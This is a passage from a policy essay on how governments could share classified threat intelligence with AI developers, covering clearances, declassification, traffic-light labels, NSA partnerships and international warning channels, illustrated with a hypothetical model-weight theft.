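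CSET also describes an arrangement in which the government can keep classified information to itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Government scientists can use classified knowledge in such a test and tell the company only what it needs to fix. This works for testing, where the company can give the government access to the model and wait for results, but it is less useful for warning of a theft, because government staff cannot lock the company's accounts themselves.

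The Center for a New American Security, another research centre in Washington, recommended more information sharing with the AI industry in *Prepared not Paralyzed*, which Hersman cites in support of her plan. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes four models for governing AI security and includes intelligence sharing in the one where companies regulate themselves with government help. All three proposals would give developers more intelligence. Hersman's goes furthest, because companies would also help run the centre where officials analyse it.

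### What the US government has ordered

AI companies asked for something similar in 2025. In its March recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic proposed classified and unclassified channels between leading developers and the intelligence agencies, and faster clearances for industry staff. CSET quotes companies that wanted President Trump to "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies".

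In October 2024 Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which directed agencies to give AI developers timely information about cyber and espionage threats. It also made CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The two presidents differ less on warnings to companies, because both wanted agencies to help developers protect their models.

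The new order is section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national intelligence office 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation. They may include:

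- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies could not carry out alone
- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The word "may" would allow an agency to comply by starting a research project without ever sharing classified information. Section 4(c) also leaves out DHS, which runs the clearance programme for company staff, so an NSA official who wanted to brief an uncleared engineer regularly would have to work with DHS or find another sponsor. The memorandum's better-known phrase about "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry comes from a passage about getting the best models to government users quickly, not about warning companies.

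The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. A developer that has fallen out with the government could therefore lose most of its government work and still receive warnings under a contract. A joint centre would be safer if membership didn't depend on contracts, because thieves could still target a company that is in a dispute with the Pentagon.

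Hersman sees section 4(c) as an opening for her centre, but says the memorandum focuses on cyber threats and treats partnerships as ad hoc arrangements.

It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline of 3 October 2026. They did not have to announce the partnerships, and Trump had also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some arrangements may be secret. The publicly known changes came from elsewhere.

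By late August the NSA already had a key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, although its deputy director would not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Trump had ordered the programme in early June. Under it, developers would give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to others. A classified process would determine which models were capable enough for review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), so a company might need cleared staff just to discuss why its model qualified.

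The day after the deadline, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that is considering mandatory incident reports. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he put the Director of National Intelligence in charge. According to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), the force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure, and CISA had no visible part in it. The task force has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations.

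Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence director a role similar to the one Rosen and Covino wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with Hersman's firewalls. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton calls for candid dialogue with companies and says that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. The task force has set up committees on reporting and response, infrastructure protection, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. A company analyst who shared an embarrassing log with the intelligence office would want to know whether the accountability committee could see it.

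In December 2026 the NSA said leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. After consulting technology companies, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices judged that the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's advice to move to newer encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. He did not say who gave the briefing.

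This suggests that officials and companies can handle some delicate matters without a joint centre of the kind Hersman describes. But AI companies had made the discoveries themselves, so there was no informant inside a hostile group to protect, and everyone had time to agree on public statements. A ten-day warning from a human source would be harder to handle without such a centre.

### Partnerships the NSA already runs

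The NSA has run partnerships of this kind for years. The oldest is the Enduring Security Framework, a working group in which officials and specialists from technology, communications and defence companies study threats that no single firm could address alone. Specialists do most of the work, and senior executives can attend classified briefings when a decision needs their authority. In 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, invited executives from Google and other technology companies to such a briefing on mobile device security. The framework shows that competitors can work together on a secret problem. But it was designed for long projects, and a group that meets periodically may be slow to notice a threat that lasts only ten days.

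The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center is closer to a daily operation. The NSA built it mainly to help defence contractors and put it outside its secure campus, where people without clearances can visit more easily. NSA analysts there can draw on their classified work to give companies unclassified indicators and advice. This gets practical help to many firms quickly, but they see less of the reasoning behind it than they would in Hersman's centre.

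In 2023 the NSA added an AI Security Center to this operation. Rosen and Covino wanted it to extend its partnerships to AI developers and data centres that hold model weights, through voluntary help with detecting and analysing threats. Section 4(c) similarly named the AI Security Center as the NSA's channel for the new partnerships. Developers could use this arrangement soon, because the NSA has staff and experience with companies. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, which may put some developers off. Hersman wants her centre to stay away from that work.

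### Employees, secondees and former intelligence officers

A joint centre needs people who can pass information between a company and an agency. Three kinds of company staff could do this, and their access to secrets differs greatly.

| | Cleared employee | Seconded employee | Former intelligence officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | At the company | At the agency or joint centre for a fixed period | At the company |
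| Access to new secrets | When an official gives a briefing | Through the daily work, within their clearance and need to know | None without a current clearance and a need to know |
| Main advantage | Can act on a warning at once | Can spot what matters before anyone writes a warning | Knows how agencies work and whom to call |
| Main weakness | Has to wait for the briefing | Loses touch with the company's systems over time | Knowledge of current threats goes out of date |

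AI developers have been hiring former intelligence and FBI officers. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who announced the AI Security Center. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

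Former intelligence officers who work at AI companies can judge whether an official's vague warning deserves attention, and officials may find them easier to trust. But once their access has ended, they are no more entitled to current intelligence than any other employee until an agency decides otherwise, and they must still keep old secrets from colleagues at the company. Their friendships with former colleagues are also a poor substitute for a formal channel, because relying on them favours companies that can afford to hire senior officials.

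Secondees, who would be on loan from their companies, suit the joint centre best. Hersman suggests rotations, liaison posts and a reserve modelled partly on the National Guard, with companies and the government sharing the cost because public salaries are much lower. The centre could also exchange staff with the Pentagon and other agencies. Anyone who works there will learn things that could benefit their employer, including how rivals defend themselves, so the secondment agreement should specify what information they may take back. Short rotations would keep secondees' knowledge current, but each replacement would need a clearance.

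The June memorandum orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. These experts would still have to enter government service, and LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. It also found that people appointed as experts or consultants may not do work that regular agency staff already do, which could be a problem in a centre where everyone is supposed to work on the same material. Both problems are reasons to place people before an emergency.

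### Researchers who are not citizens

The main objection to the centre is that many of the people who understand the models best cannot get a clearance. The United States normally reserves clearances for its citizens. An agency can sometimes give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access, but only to material that it could release to that person's country. A Chinese citizen who helped build a model could be the best person to interpret a warning about Chinese spies, but would almost certainly not be allowed to hear it.

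The available figures show that a large share of AI researchers come from abroad, although none measures citizenship and company figures are not public. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work. MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

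These numbers probably overstate the problem for any one developer. Someone born abroad may have been an American citizen for decades, and someone with a foreign degree may have been born in the United States. The MacroPolo sample also includes people who work outside the country. Even if 70 per cent of a developer's 1,000 researchers were not citizens, 300 would be, and the centre might need only five of them. This reply, which Hersman's plan implies, answers the worry about numbers.

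It does not fully answer the worry about expertise, because the most useful person may be among the other 700. How much this matters depends on the warning. To respond to a theft carried out with stolen logins, the centre needs people who run security and control accounts, and a company can plan to have citizens in a few of those posts. To work out whether a new model could help design a pathogen, the centre may need one of the few people who trained or tested that model. The worry is therefore strongest in biology, where Hersman wants to begin.

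Just Security proposes light vetting for most foreign employees, closer questions about foreign contacts for those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and the strictest scrutiny for anyone who could move raw weights. In California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, applicants can request certain reports that outside investigators write about them, which discourages companies from commissioning checks for foreign influence. The government could help by keeping sensitive findings to itself and giving the company only a recommendation.

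But even if a company has vetted a non-citizen and trusts them with its model weights, only the government can clear them to see classified information.

Companies also have reason to fear that a centre would divide their staff between citizens and foreigners. The administration had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. If officials began to judge researchers' trustworthiness by whether they held a clearance, developers might give the sensitive work to citizens and lose talented people to foreign competitors. Companies can reduce that risk by treating posts in the centre as security jobs that do not affect promotion or access to models.

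In the invented test case, the centre would help most if it had already been running for some time. A secondee from the developer in A might recognise from the informant's description that the stolen logins belong to contractors who maintain the weight servers. The service could then ask the developer to check a few dozen accounts, which would attract less attention than resetting thousands. If the secondee spotted a similar description in an earlier report, the company might have more than ten days. The developers in B and C would have no secondees at the centre. Under Hersman's network, B's government might hear quickly because its AI institute already works with A's, though originator control would still apply. C's developer would have to rely on whatever A was willing to release with the secrets removed.

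## The case for taking the secrets out and warning every firm

A warning can be very useful to a developer's security team even if it leaves out its source. If the team knows what the thieves want, how they plan to get in and roughly when, it can restrict accounts and watch the right servers. It gains little protection from knowing that the warning came from an informant. Supporters of removing the secrets therefore think governments should put less effort into giving people security clearances and more into writing warnings that anyone may read.

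A warning with the secrets taken out avoids most of the problems with clearances. Nobody has to pass a background investigation or travel to a secure room to read it. The head of security can forward it to the engineer who controls the logins and to a researcher with a foreign passport. Officials can also send the same text to the cloud provider whose machines hold the weights.

A warning with the secrets removed can also reach more companies. A full classified briefing might make one developer's models very hard to steal, but thieves could still target two other developers with similar models. A vaguer warning to all three could do more good if it is specific enough for each to act on.

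### From a secret report to a text anyone may read

The tear line is the usual starting point for taking secrets out of a report. The text below the line gives the report's substance but leaves out anything that would identify the source, the collection method or an operation. The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2012. Analysts should write the text below the line for as many readers as they can without endangering sources.

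Text below a tear line can still be classified. A Top Secret report may have a Secret tear line, which helps an allied government or a company with cleared staff. For a company without cleared staff, someone has to write an unclassified version.

Someone with the right authority must also approve the lower marking. Under Obama's classification order, this can be the official who first classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone the agency head has authorised in writing. The Director of National Intelligence can also order an intelligence agency to downgrade information after consulting its head. This could matter in an emergency, because an agency that runs an informant has good reason to refuse a downgrade. It doesn't help with a report from a foreign service, because that service keeps originator control.

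Analysts can write the tear line much faster when they write the report, because they still remember which details point to the source. Otherwise, an agency that wants to warn a company has to ask the originator for a releasable version, perhaps on a weekend.

Once a text is unclassified, officials may still not want it on the internet. They can mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of cyber incident response teams. The labels state how far a recipient may pass the text on:

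- **TLP:RED** is only for the people who receive it directly, such as those in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER** may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** may go to the recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not to the public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** may go to anyone.

These labels depend on trust, because a company that ignores one does not face prosecution for leaking classified information, though it may receive fewer warnings afterwards. A cloud provider with an AMBER notice may warn a developer that rents its machines, because the developer is its client, but a developer with the same notice would have to ask the sender before telling its cloud provider, which is a supplier. Officials who want both companies to act should therefore send the notice to each of them directly.

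Cyber agencies in several countries can reach the widest audience by publishing a joint advisory. In May 2023, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies published one on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. They listed commands that the group had typed into victims' computers, so that defenders could search their own records for them. Defenders could do this without knowing which agency had discovered what. Firms in every country can use a joint advisory, and a developer that distrusts one government may believe a warning backed by five. But a joint advisory can take longer to prepare, because each agency has to approve the text.

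Agencies still use this format regularly. On 8 October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and others issued an advisory on how hackers linked to the Chinese government steal sensitive data. Other joint warnings are too general to guide an engineer. In June the Five Eyes warned that the most advanced AI could soon accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A company might spend more on security after reading that warning, but it would not know which account to lock.

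### Rewriting the test case

The hypothetical test case shows what a company loses as officials take the secrets out of a warning. Suppose the informant speaks to the service on 1 March and the theft is due by 11 March.

| Version | Who may read it | Text | What the reader no longer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret report | A few officials in A | "A member of the group who attends its planning meetings told us on 1 March that it has staff logins for the developers in A, B and C. It will use them to copy model weights by 11 March. He has been right before, but we have no second source." | – |
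| Secret tear line | Cleared company staff in A, and B's government | "A group has staff logins for the developers in A, B and C and plans to copy their model weights by 11 March. We have moderate confidence in this." | Where the report came from and why the service believes it |
| Unclassified notice, TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Staff at the three developers who need it | "Thieves may have working logins for your staff and may try to copy your model weights in the next two weeks." | The other targets, the exact date and how sure the service is |
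| Public advisory, TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | "Thieves may use stolen staff logins to copy model weights. AI developers should limit which accounts can reach weights and watch for large transfers." | Which developers are in danger, and that the danger is imminent |

The Secret version keeps almost everything a defender needs. The public version leaves out so much that a developer might file it with a dozen similar notices. The case for removing secrets therefore depends mainly on the third version. From it, each developer learns that it is a target and has about two weeks, but cannot tell whether "may" means a rumour or a near certainty.

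Officials can make the third version more persuasive without revealing more about the informant. They could add a recommendation, such as "reset the logins of everyone who can reach the weights within five days". They could also look for less sensitive evidence of the same threat. For example, if someone is selling the stolen logins on a criminal forum, the service can point the developers to the listing, which they can check themselves.

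Officials could also send the notice to thirty developers. If it leaked, the group would not learn that the service had seen its list of three targets. But each recipient would have less reason to believe it was a target, and the twenty-seven that were not targets would disrupt their work unnecessarily and might respond more slowly to the next notice.

The developer in C gains the most from this approach. It can receive the third version, even though C has no security agreement with A, because that version contains nothing classified. A still has to approve the release, and someone has to know whom to contact at the company.

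### When American agencies have a duty to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victim when they have credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The duty protects foreigners as well as Americans and covers threats against a business or a building. If officials are unsure whether a threat qualifies, they should lean towards warning.

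The directive doesn't cover theft. In the test case, the service would have no duty to warn anyone that thieves planned to copy model weights, even if the stolen model might later help someone make a weapon. That danger would be too uncertain to count as a specific and impending threat to anyone. If the thieves planned to kidnap an engineer to get a login, the duty would apply, and a senior officer would need a reason to waive it.

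One permitted reason for a waiver is that a warning would unduly endanger sources or methods, including those of a foreign government that supplied the information. Even so, the directive would be a useful model for a duty to warn AI developers. At present, an official who knows of a planned theft can stay silent without giving a reason. Under a similar rule, the official would have to warn the company or get a waiver.

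American officials have used the policy to warn even hostile states. In March 2024 they told Russia about a planned attack in Moscow, and the US embassy there publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. Fifteen days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside the city. Three days before the attack, Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. The embassy's alert named no source and was right about the kind of target, but wrong about the timing. A developer in a country on bad terms with the United States might be as suspicious of an American warning about its model weights.

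### Channels open to AI companies

AI companies already have some ways to exchange unclassified warnings with the US government. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for AI security incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its main partnership with companies. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. The playbook has one checklist for attacks in progress, another for newly discovered vulnerabilities, and directions for situations such as suspicious behaviour.

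Much of the playbook came out of two exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first, and Scale AI, a supplier of training data, hosted the second, which simulated an AI incident in the financial sector. Participants told Axios that meeting officials in person had made them more willing to share confidential information. That willingness may be harder to sustain now that cuts have reduced the Collaborative's staff. Taking part has always been voluntary, and Scale AI's head of security said his company would keep sharing information with its partners even if the programme closed.

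The government has also been planning an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC, like the ones banks and power companies use. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for one to share information and intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be the first built around a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies were still reviewing a draft memo on how to set it up and that there was no timeline. The government was considering several options and wanted to avoid a poor design that would lead companies to set up a rival group.

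An AI-ISAC would give officials one place to send a TLP:AMBER or TLP:GREEN notice and could pass it on to many firms within minutes. The developers in B and C would be reached only if the AI-ISAC admitted foreign members. CISA was also replacing the 2006 legal framework for its meetings with infrastructure companies. Andersen said the new version would allow working groups on particular topics and include companies that had no clear place under the old one. That could help AI developers, whose status as critical infrastructure is uncertain.

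In 2026 the administration also gave the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can tell companies which flaw to fix without revealing who found it. It would help less in the test case, where the thieves have working logins and don't need to exploit a flaw.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the US government warned almost every company in the world about the AI companies' encryption discoveries but left out the most sensitive details.

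On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography underlies two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Before publishing its results, Anthropic showed them to the US government and to a new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The panel noted that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

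The NSA's warning about encryption in current use followed on Wednesday 2 December and did not name the AI companies or the encryption. The agency told operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

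A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic announced, and would not name the companies behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agencies said only that the companies had come forward "recently", so outsiders cannot tell how long the government took to warn everyone else.

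By Wednesday night at least some companies knew more than the public. The companies that made the discoveries had helped the agencies assess the danger. Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, was one of the eight companies that endorsed the government's advice that evening. Its chief executive told the public not to ignore or underestimate the matter. It is unclear whether the other endorsers that had not made discoveries also received briefings.

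Foreign governments responded on Thursday 3 December. A spokesperson for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said there had been no attack and no data had been compromised, according to Arab News. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with valuable data or critical systems to move to post-quantum encryption. The European Commission said it shared the NSA's concerns. It is unclear from these responses whether Washington had told the British government or the Commission which encryption was affected. All eight companies that backed the advice are American, and there is no clear evidence that any foreign firm received a briefing.

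A foreign company could still follow much of the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to list every place where they use encryption, plan replacements for old equipment and buy systems that can switch to new algorithms later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. It also told them to isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An engineer can do all of this without knowing what the AI companies found, which supports the case for taking the secrets out.

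### How much vagueness a warning can bear

Critics can point to the confusion that followed the warning. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised companies to upgrade quickly. Specialists disagreed about what had prompted the warning. Infosecurity Magazine linked it to Anthropic's research, which the US official had ruled out, and also quoted a security executive who thought a rumour about RSA, a widely used encryption method, had prompted it.

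The government warned of a "significant threat", in the NSA's phrase, but also said there was no immediate one. These messages were consistent, because replacing encryption takes years and it can be urgent to start even when nobody is about to break it. But a busy executive might remember only one of them. The joint statement also lacked timelines, technical requirements and details of the affected encryption, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A bank that already planned to finish its upgrade by 2030 could not judge whether to spend more to finish by 2028.

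Anthropic's announcement two days earlier was much easier to check because the company had published its findings. Five members of the review group discussed them with Fortune, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said an attack would need computing resources far beyond what is realistic. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the official standards. Companies could therefore weigh independent opinions about Anthropic's discovery within days, but they had to take the NSA's word about the other discovery.

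Supporters of removing secrets can reply that this warning did not need to be precise. Companies had to upgrade their encryption anyway, and the advice would have been much the same whichever algorithm was affected. That is a good answer for a slow threat with a standard remedy, but a weaker one for the theft in the test case, where a developer must decide within days whether to interrupt an expensive training run.

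### Late warnings and exposed sources

Editing also takes time. If officials in A spend six of the ten days agreeing on a text, the developers have four days to act on it. The September 2026 advisory on distillation reached the public more than a year after OpenAI had begun banning suspected accounts. The encryption warning came too late for some information, because adversaries had already collected encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Philip Reiner, who runs a research group called the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the government had moved fast but that data already stolen was "on an even tighter clock".

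Delay is partly a choice, because officials can release secrets quickly when leaders insist, as they did with American intelligence on Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. For AI developers, an intelligence service could agree on standard wording for stolen logins, corrupt insiders and other common threats before any emergency. A duty officer would then need approval only for the target and the time. This would probably save days, though it would not speed up consent from a foreign service where that was needed.

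The hardest problem is that adversaries can read public warnings. Suppose A publishes its advisory about stolen logins and model weights on 5 March. The group has six days left and knows that only its members had heard the plan. It may cancel the theft, which protects the weights, and then look for the informant. A private notice to three developers is safer, but they could still alert the group by resetting every login at once.

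The encryption warning carried a similar risk. The NSA had told the world that AI systems could find weaknesses in encryption still in use, and a hostile government might now look for the same ones. Experts quoted by Hindustan Times were already drawing conclusions about elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way to protect internet traffic. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve for its most sensitive systems, without saying that any of them had been weakened. If one of them was vulnerable, the list made it harder for attackers to tell which one, but it also left companies unsure what they most urgently needed to replace.

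## The case for leaving each government to warn its own firms

A state can warn developers abroad without publishing its intelligence, by informing other governments and letting each of them brief the companies on its own soil. Friendly intelligence services already exchange secret reports under rules that both sides know. Supporters of this position would run the international warning channel between governments, and companies would be involved only once a warning reached their own country.

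If an official from state A calls a developer in state B, the developer may suspect that the caller is a fraudster or a spy, and B's government may resent a foreign service approaching companies on its territory. B's officials probably already know the developer's head of security. They can send technicians to help, and they may have legal powers over a company that ignores them. They may also have other intelligence about the group the warning concerns, which would make the warning more convincing.

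Starting with a few trusted states is also quicker than waiting for a universal agreement. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. They propose a small coalition, beginning with the American and British AI institutes, that would assess AI threats together while regulation stays national. They would not automatically include every member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, though they think its habits of trust are worth copying. Their coalition would involve more joint work than is needed for each government to warn its own firms, but their argument against waiting for everyone supports that approach too.

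### How a secret crosses a border lawfully

Two states usually sign a security agreement before they share classified information. Japan, for example, signed one with the United States in 2007, with Australia in 2012 and with Britain in 2013. Such an agreement typically sets out which classification levels match, requires the recipient to protect the information about as well as the sender does, and forbids the recipient to pass it to a third state without consent. Britain dropped its Confidential level in 2014, so it and the United States have to agree on which British level applies to an American Confidential report. A security agreement does not oblige either state to share anything.

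To send a particular report from A to B, officials then have to do several things:

1. They decide which countries may see it, and mark it accordingly. The American marking "REL TO USA, GBR" permits release to Britain, while "NOFORN" rules out all foreigners.
2. If the report draws on another state's intelligence, they ask that state for its consent.
3. They choose between showing the report to B's officials and handing over a copy. American intelligence rules treat these as separate permissions, because a copy is harder to control.
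4. They send it through an embassy or a secure government network, never straight to a company.
5. B asks A whether it may brief the developer, unless A has already agreed.

The last step is the easiest to speed up. A can include the permission in the report itself, for instance by allowing B to brief cleared security staff at the named developer. Otherwise B's officials may spend a weekend waiting for A's answer while the thieves prepare.

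Many security agreements also provide for mutual recognition of clearances. B's security authority confirms in writing that a person holds a clearance at a stated level, and A accepts this without repeating the investigation. Recognition saves months, but it only establishes that B has vetted the person. A still decides whether to release the report to B's nationals and whether this person has a need to know.

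Suppose a Japanese engineer holds a Japanese clearance that the United States accepts as equivalent to Secret. She still cannot read a Secret report marked for release only to Britain. If analysts mark the report for release to Japan, she can read it only if her work requires it and her government arranges a secure room. The United States is cautious because a clearance records one government's judgement that it can trust someone with its own secrets. Japanese investigators did not ask whether she would protect an American informant, and American prosecutors might be unable to bring her to trial if she leaked American secrets.

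### What governments can already do for firms at home

This position depends on whether the government in country B can do anything useful with a secret it receives. Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia have each found a different way to give companies more access to intelligence.

| Scheme | Legal basis | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Industry 100 | No statute of its own; it relies on the general power of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to advise on protecting information, under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Began in 2017 with the aim of bringing in 100 company staff |
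| Japan: clearance law | Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, in force since 16 May 2025 | Companies that meet security standards and work with secrets about infrastructure or supply chains |
| Japan: active cyber defence law | Passed on 16 May 2025, taking effect in stages up to 2027 | Major operators in fifteen infrastructure sectors |
| Canada: wider disclosure by the intelligence service | Amendments to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act, made in June 2024 | Any person or organisation, one disclosure at a time |
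| Australia: Trusted Information Sharing Network | A voluntary network alongside the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Industry groups across critical infrastructure; the act covers eleven sectors |

Industry 100 is the closest of these to a joint centre. Companies second specialists to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The specialists usually work there part-time and stay on their employer's payroll. They need clearances. Because they return to their company every week, they keep up with its systems. A developer with one secondee there could get a warning explained quickly. But a hundred places spread over the whole economy would not leave many for AI.

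Japan had further to go, because its 2013 secrecy law dealt mainly with defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and about 97 per cent of the roughly 130,000 people cleared under it were officials. A 2024 clearance law lets ministries share economic secrets with approved companies whose staff agree to background checks, and anyone who leaks those secrets faces up to five years in prison. The law was meant partly to give Japanese companies clearances that allies would accept. An AI developer would still need a ministry to treat threats to its models as threats to infrastructure or an essential supply chain.

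Japan's cyber defence law lets the government do more than warn companies. Under independent oversight, the government may analyse some of the internet traffic that crosses its borders, and the police and armed forces may disable servers used in an attack. Infrastructure operators must report intrusions, and a council lets officials share sensitive information with companies that accept a duty of secrecy. If B had such powers in the test case, it might block the servers the thieves planned to copy the weights to, which would help the developer even if nobody there had a clearance.

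Before 2024, Canada's intelligence service could share classified information outside the federal government only in narrow circumstances. It may now do so to help people and organisations resist threats to national security, provided it has already given the information to a federal department whose work it concerns. It may not use this power to identify another Canadian company or to reveal personal information about anyone in Canada except the recipient. Under this power, the service could therefore warn two Canadian developers facing the same thieves, but it could not tell either one that the other was a target.

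Australia's network has brought infrastructure companies and officials together since 2003. It is better suited to sharing advice that many firms need than to passing on a secret that concerns only one. Cloud providers fit into it easily because Australian law regulates data storage and processing as a sector, but an AI developer that rents all its computers may not.

Officials also have to understand the warnings they pass on. Hersman warns that most states know far less about AI than the United States and Britain do, and expects the gap to widen because few foreigners have access to the most advanced models. A government without its own AI specialists might forward A's warning accurately but be unable to answer the developer's questions about it.

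### A relay modelled on the health regulations

Links between pairs of governments become awkward when a warning concerns twenty countries. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, offer a model for relaying warnings among many countries. Each state names a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent report of disease, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the event may amount to an international emergency. States must also report evidence of certain risks outside their territory, such as infected travellers arriving from abroad.

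The WHO may also pick up rumours from doctors or the press. Before acting on a rumour, it has to ask the state concerned to verify it, and the state has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. The WHO may keep its source confidential only when it can justify doing so. If the state turns down an offer of help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other states what it knows.

The regulations are stricter about information that a state has volunteered. The WHO can use it to assess the risk and offer help, but may not generally share it with other states unless the state agrees or one of these conditions holds:

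- the WHO has declared an international emergency
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state cannot carry them out
- travel or trade makes immediate international measures necessary

Even then, the WHO must consult the state where the outbreak is happening. States accept a duty to report partly because they know in advance when the WHO may repeat what they have told it.

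An AI relay could borrow the focal points and the verification request. In the test case, A might have the relay ask C's focal point whether C's developer had seen unusual logins by staff who can reach its model weights. The question would be unclassified, and C would have 24 hours to put it to the developer. If the developer found such logins, it would have its own evidence, and A would not have had to release any. But if the thieves had not yet used the staff's accounts, the developer would find nothing and might relax.

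The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how such a relay can stall. The WHO learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice by the city's health authorities and from an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for a reply. The regulations provide no penalty for a late answer. Two days would be a fifth of a ten-day plot. Zelikow and colleagues count the WHO among the discouraging precedents for universal control of dangerous technology.

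The relay would also need the states that have the intelligence to take part. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it may have little interest in a similar body for AI.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are trying to build a link between their governments without the trust that a security agreement assumes. They first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023, and talks began in Switzerland the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four people who were there, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

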